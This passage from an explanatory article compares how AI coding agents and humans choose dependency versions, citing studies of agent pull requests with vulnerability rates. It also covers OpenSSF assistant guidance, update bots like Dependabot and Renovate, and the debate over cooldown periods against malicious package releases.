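Putting the rule in the agent's standing instructions takes less work. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a guide for AI code assistants with sample instructions to use the language's official package manager, prefer the latest stable release and avoid hallucinated dependencies. In *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) justify the guide by arguing that an assistant's results depend heavily on what the developer asks for.

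The evidence for such instructions is mixed. When Wang and colleagues told models to avoid vulnerable versions, the share of vulnerable versions barely changed. But those models couldn't look anything up, so they may not have known which versions were vulnerable. An agent, however, can run `cargo add` when told to. Sharma and colleagues think this instruction could prevent the stale Cargo runs, but they didn't test it, and they warn that an agent may ignore it.

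The guide also recommends locking each GitHub action to a specific SHA, the long identifier of one exact version of its code. A SHA has no pattern a model could continue, so an agent that writes one from memory instead of looking it up may well invent it. YUL avoids this by including the correct SHA in its message.

### What agents changed in real projects

Two studies examine a collection of pull requests that agents made to popular GitHub projects. Pull requests are proposed changes that maintainers can review before accepting. The agents include Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex. One study used a November 2025 copy of the collection, so its results describe agents that are at least a year old. Neither study counted nonexistent versions.

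Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes. They checked each added or updated version against the vulnerabilities public when the pull request was opened. The table's total for human dependency changes comes from subtraction.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
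| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46 percent) | 659 (1.64 percent) |
| Vulnerable choices with a patched version available | 86.58 percent | 83.31 percent |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose a known-vulnerable version about 1.5 times as often as humans did. They also introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while humans fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

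The agents and humans probably had different tasks. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the tasks were the same, but the human pull requests averaged 9.6 dependency changes each and the agents' only 1.6. If the human group included more large clean-ups of old dependencies, it would fix more vulnerabilities regardless of who did the work. A fair comparison would give both groups the same tasks in the same projects.

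Of the vulnerable versions that agents chose, 36.8 percent could be patched only by moving to a new major version, compared with 12.9 percent of those that humans chose. This difference is harder to explain by the choice of tasks than the other results. It means the agents' vulnerable versions were often further behind, which fits the preference for old releases that Wang and colleagues found in models working from memory.

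Even so, 2.46 percent is far below the rates in PinTrace. Much of that gap exists because PinTrace covered only libraries with recorded flaws and counted whole tasks instead of single versions. Access to a real project and a package manager may also have helped the agents, but these studies can't show how much.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) covers 26,760 pull requests by coding agents in four groups of languages. Of these, 345, or 1.3 percent, added a new dependency. The agents gave a version for 75 percent of the new dependencies, from 47 percent in C# to 100 percent in Go and in JavaScript/TypeScript. The study doesn't distinguish versions that a model typed from those that a package manager wrote.

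The 1.3 percent may be too low. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 added dependencies in agents' pull requests, while Singla and colleagues' figures work out to about 24,000 in the same collection. Singla and colleagues covered more ecosystems, and the two teams used different software to extract dependencies, but a more than tenfold gap is hard to explain by coverage alone. In JavaScript and TypeScript, Twist and Zhang found only 9 pull requests that added dependencies, averaging more than ten dependencies each, so their method may have mostly caught new projects.

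### Update bots

A project may not need a language model for routine upgrades. Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot are bots that look for newer versions of a project's dependencies and open a pull request for each update. Their task is close to the one Sonatype gave GPT-5, but they choose from releases already in the registry, so they shouldn't propose a version that doesn't exist. Dependabot also covers Maven and GitHub Actions, where the agents in the YUL study were most often out of date.

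Bots solve only part of the problem. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, but that developers accepted only about a third of the requests. Breaking changes were one of their main concerns. Bots also can't check a dependency until somebody has uploaded it to the project's repository. Sharma and colleagues point out that an agent may already have installed and run a stale version by then.

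### The newest release or one a few days old

Installing the latest release brings in fixes quickly but can bring in malware. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which stayed available for roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. This was almost certainly the attack that produced color 5.0.1, the hijacked release GPT-5 recommended. During those two hours, a check like YUL's would have steered an agent towards the malicious version because it was the latest.

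Several tools now wait before they use a new release. Renovate introduced such a setting in 2019 because npm lets maintainers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Most of the newer waiting periods are meant to stop malware instead.

| Tool | Default wait | Treatment of security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days | Proposes them immediately |
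| pnpm 11 | 1 day | Its audit command can exempt them from the wait |
| npm | None | A wait set by the user can block them |

Dependabot has had a default cooldown since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Kochan's *pnpm 11.0* describes the corresponding change in pnpm, an alternative to npm's package manager. Few projects used Dependabot's cooldown before it became the default. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories, or 9 percent, had turned it on by the end of April 2026, most commonly with a seven-day wait.

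Waiting briefly before installing new releases would have stopped many known attacks. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found eight had a window of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Both counts can include only detected attacks, so they probably overstate how well waiting works against malware in general. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant.

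Sonatype makes a similar objection in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, calling time "a pretty weak proxy" for trust and arguing that waiting delays fixes. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this argument, but others share the concern about delay. eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises automatic updates wherever possible, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and attackers' first use of it from weeks to hours.

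A three-day delay is small for ordinary updates. Datadog, a software monitoring company, found that the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, according to Sharma and colleagues. But three days can be far too long when attackers are already using a flaw, so the exemption for security fixes matters more than the exact length of the wait. If npm's delay setting blocks a fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version and reports an error.

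Another objection is that people who wait rely on others to install new releases first and discover the malware. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. The registry could notify the package's maintainers during that time, and they might spot a release they hadn't authorised. Security scanners can also examine a new release before many people install it, so waiting can help even if everybody waits.

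Lockfiles protect the versions a project already has, but they don't help if an agent adds a package during an attack, because the lockfile then records the malicious version. Indirect dependencies need protection too. According to Renovate's *minimum release age*, when a project sets a waiting period, Renovate passes a cutoff date to npm, which ignores releases after that date throughout the dependency tree.

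A waiting period can conflict with a check that requires the latest release. Suppose a project configures npm to ignore releases less than seven days old, and a package published a new version yesterday. YUL, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, would reject an exact request for the previous version, while npm would not install the new one. An agent would do better to take the newest release that is older than the waiting period, unless a more recent one fixes a known flaw. It would need release dates and vulnerability records, both of which are publicly available.
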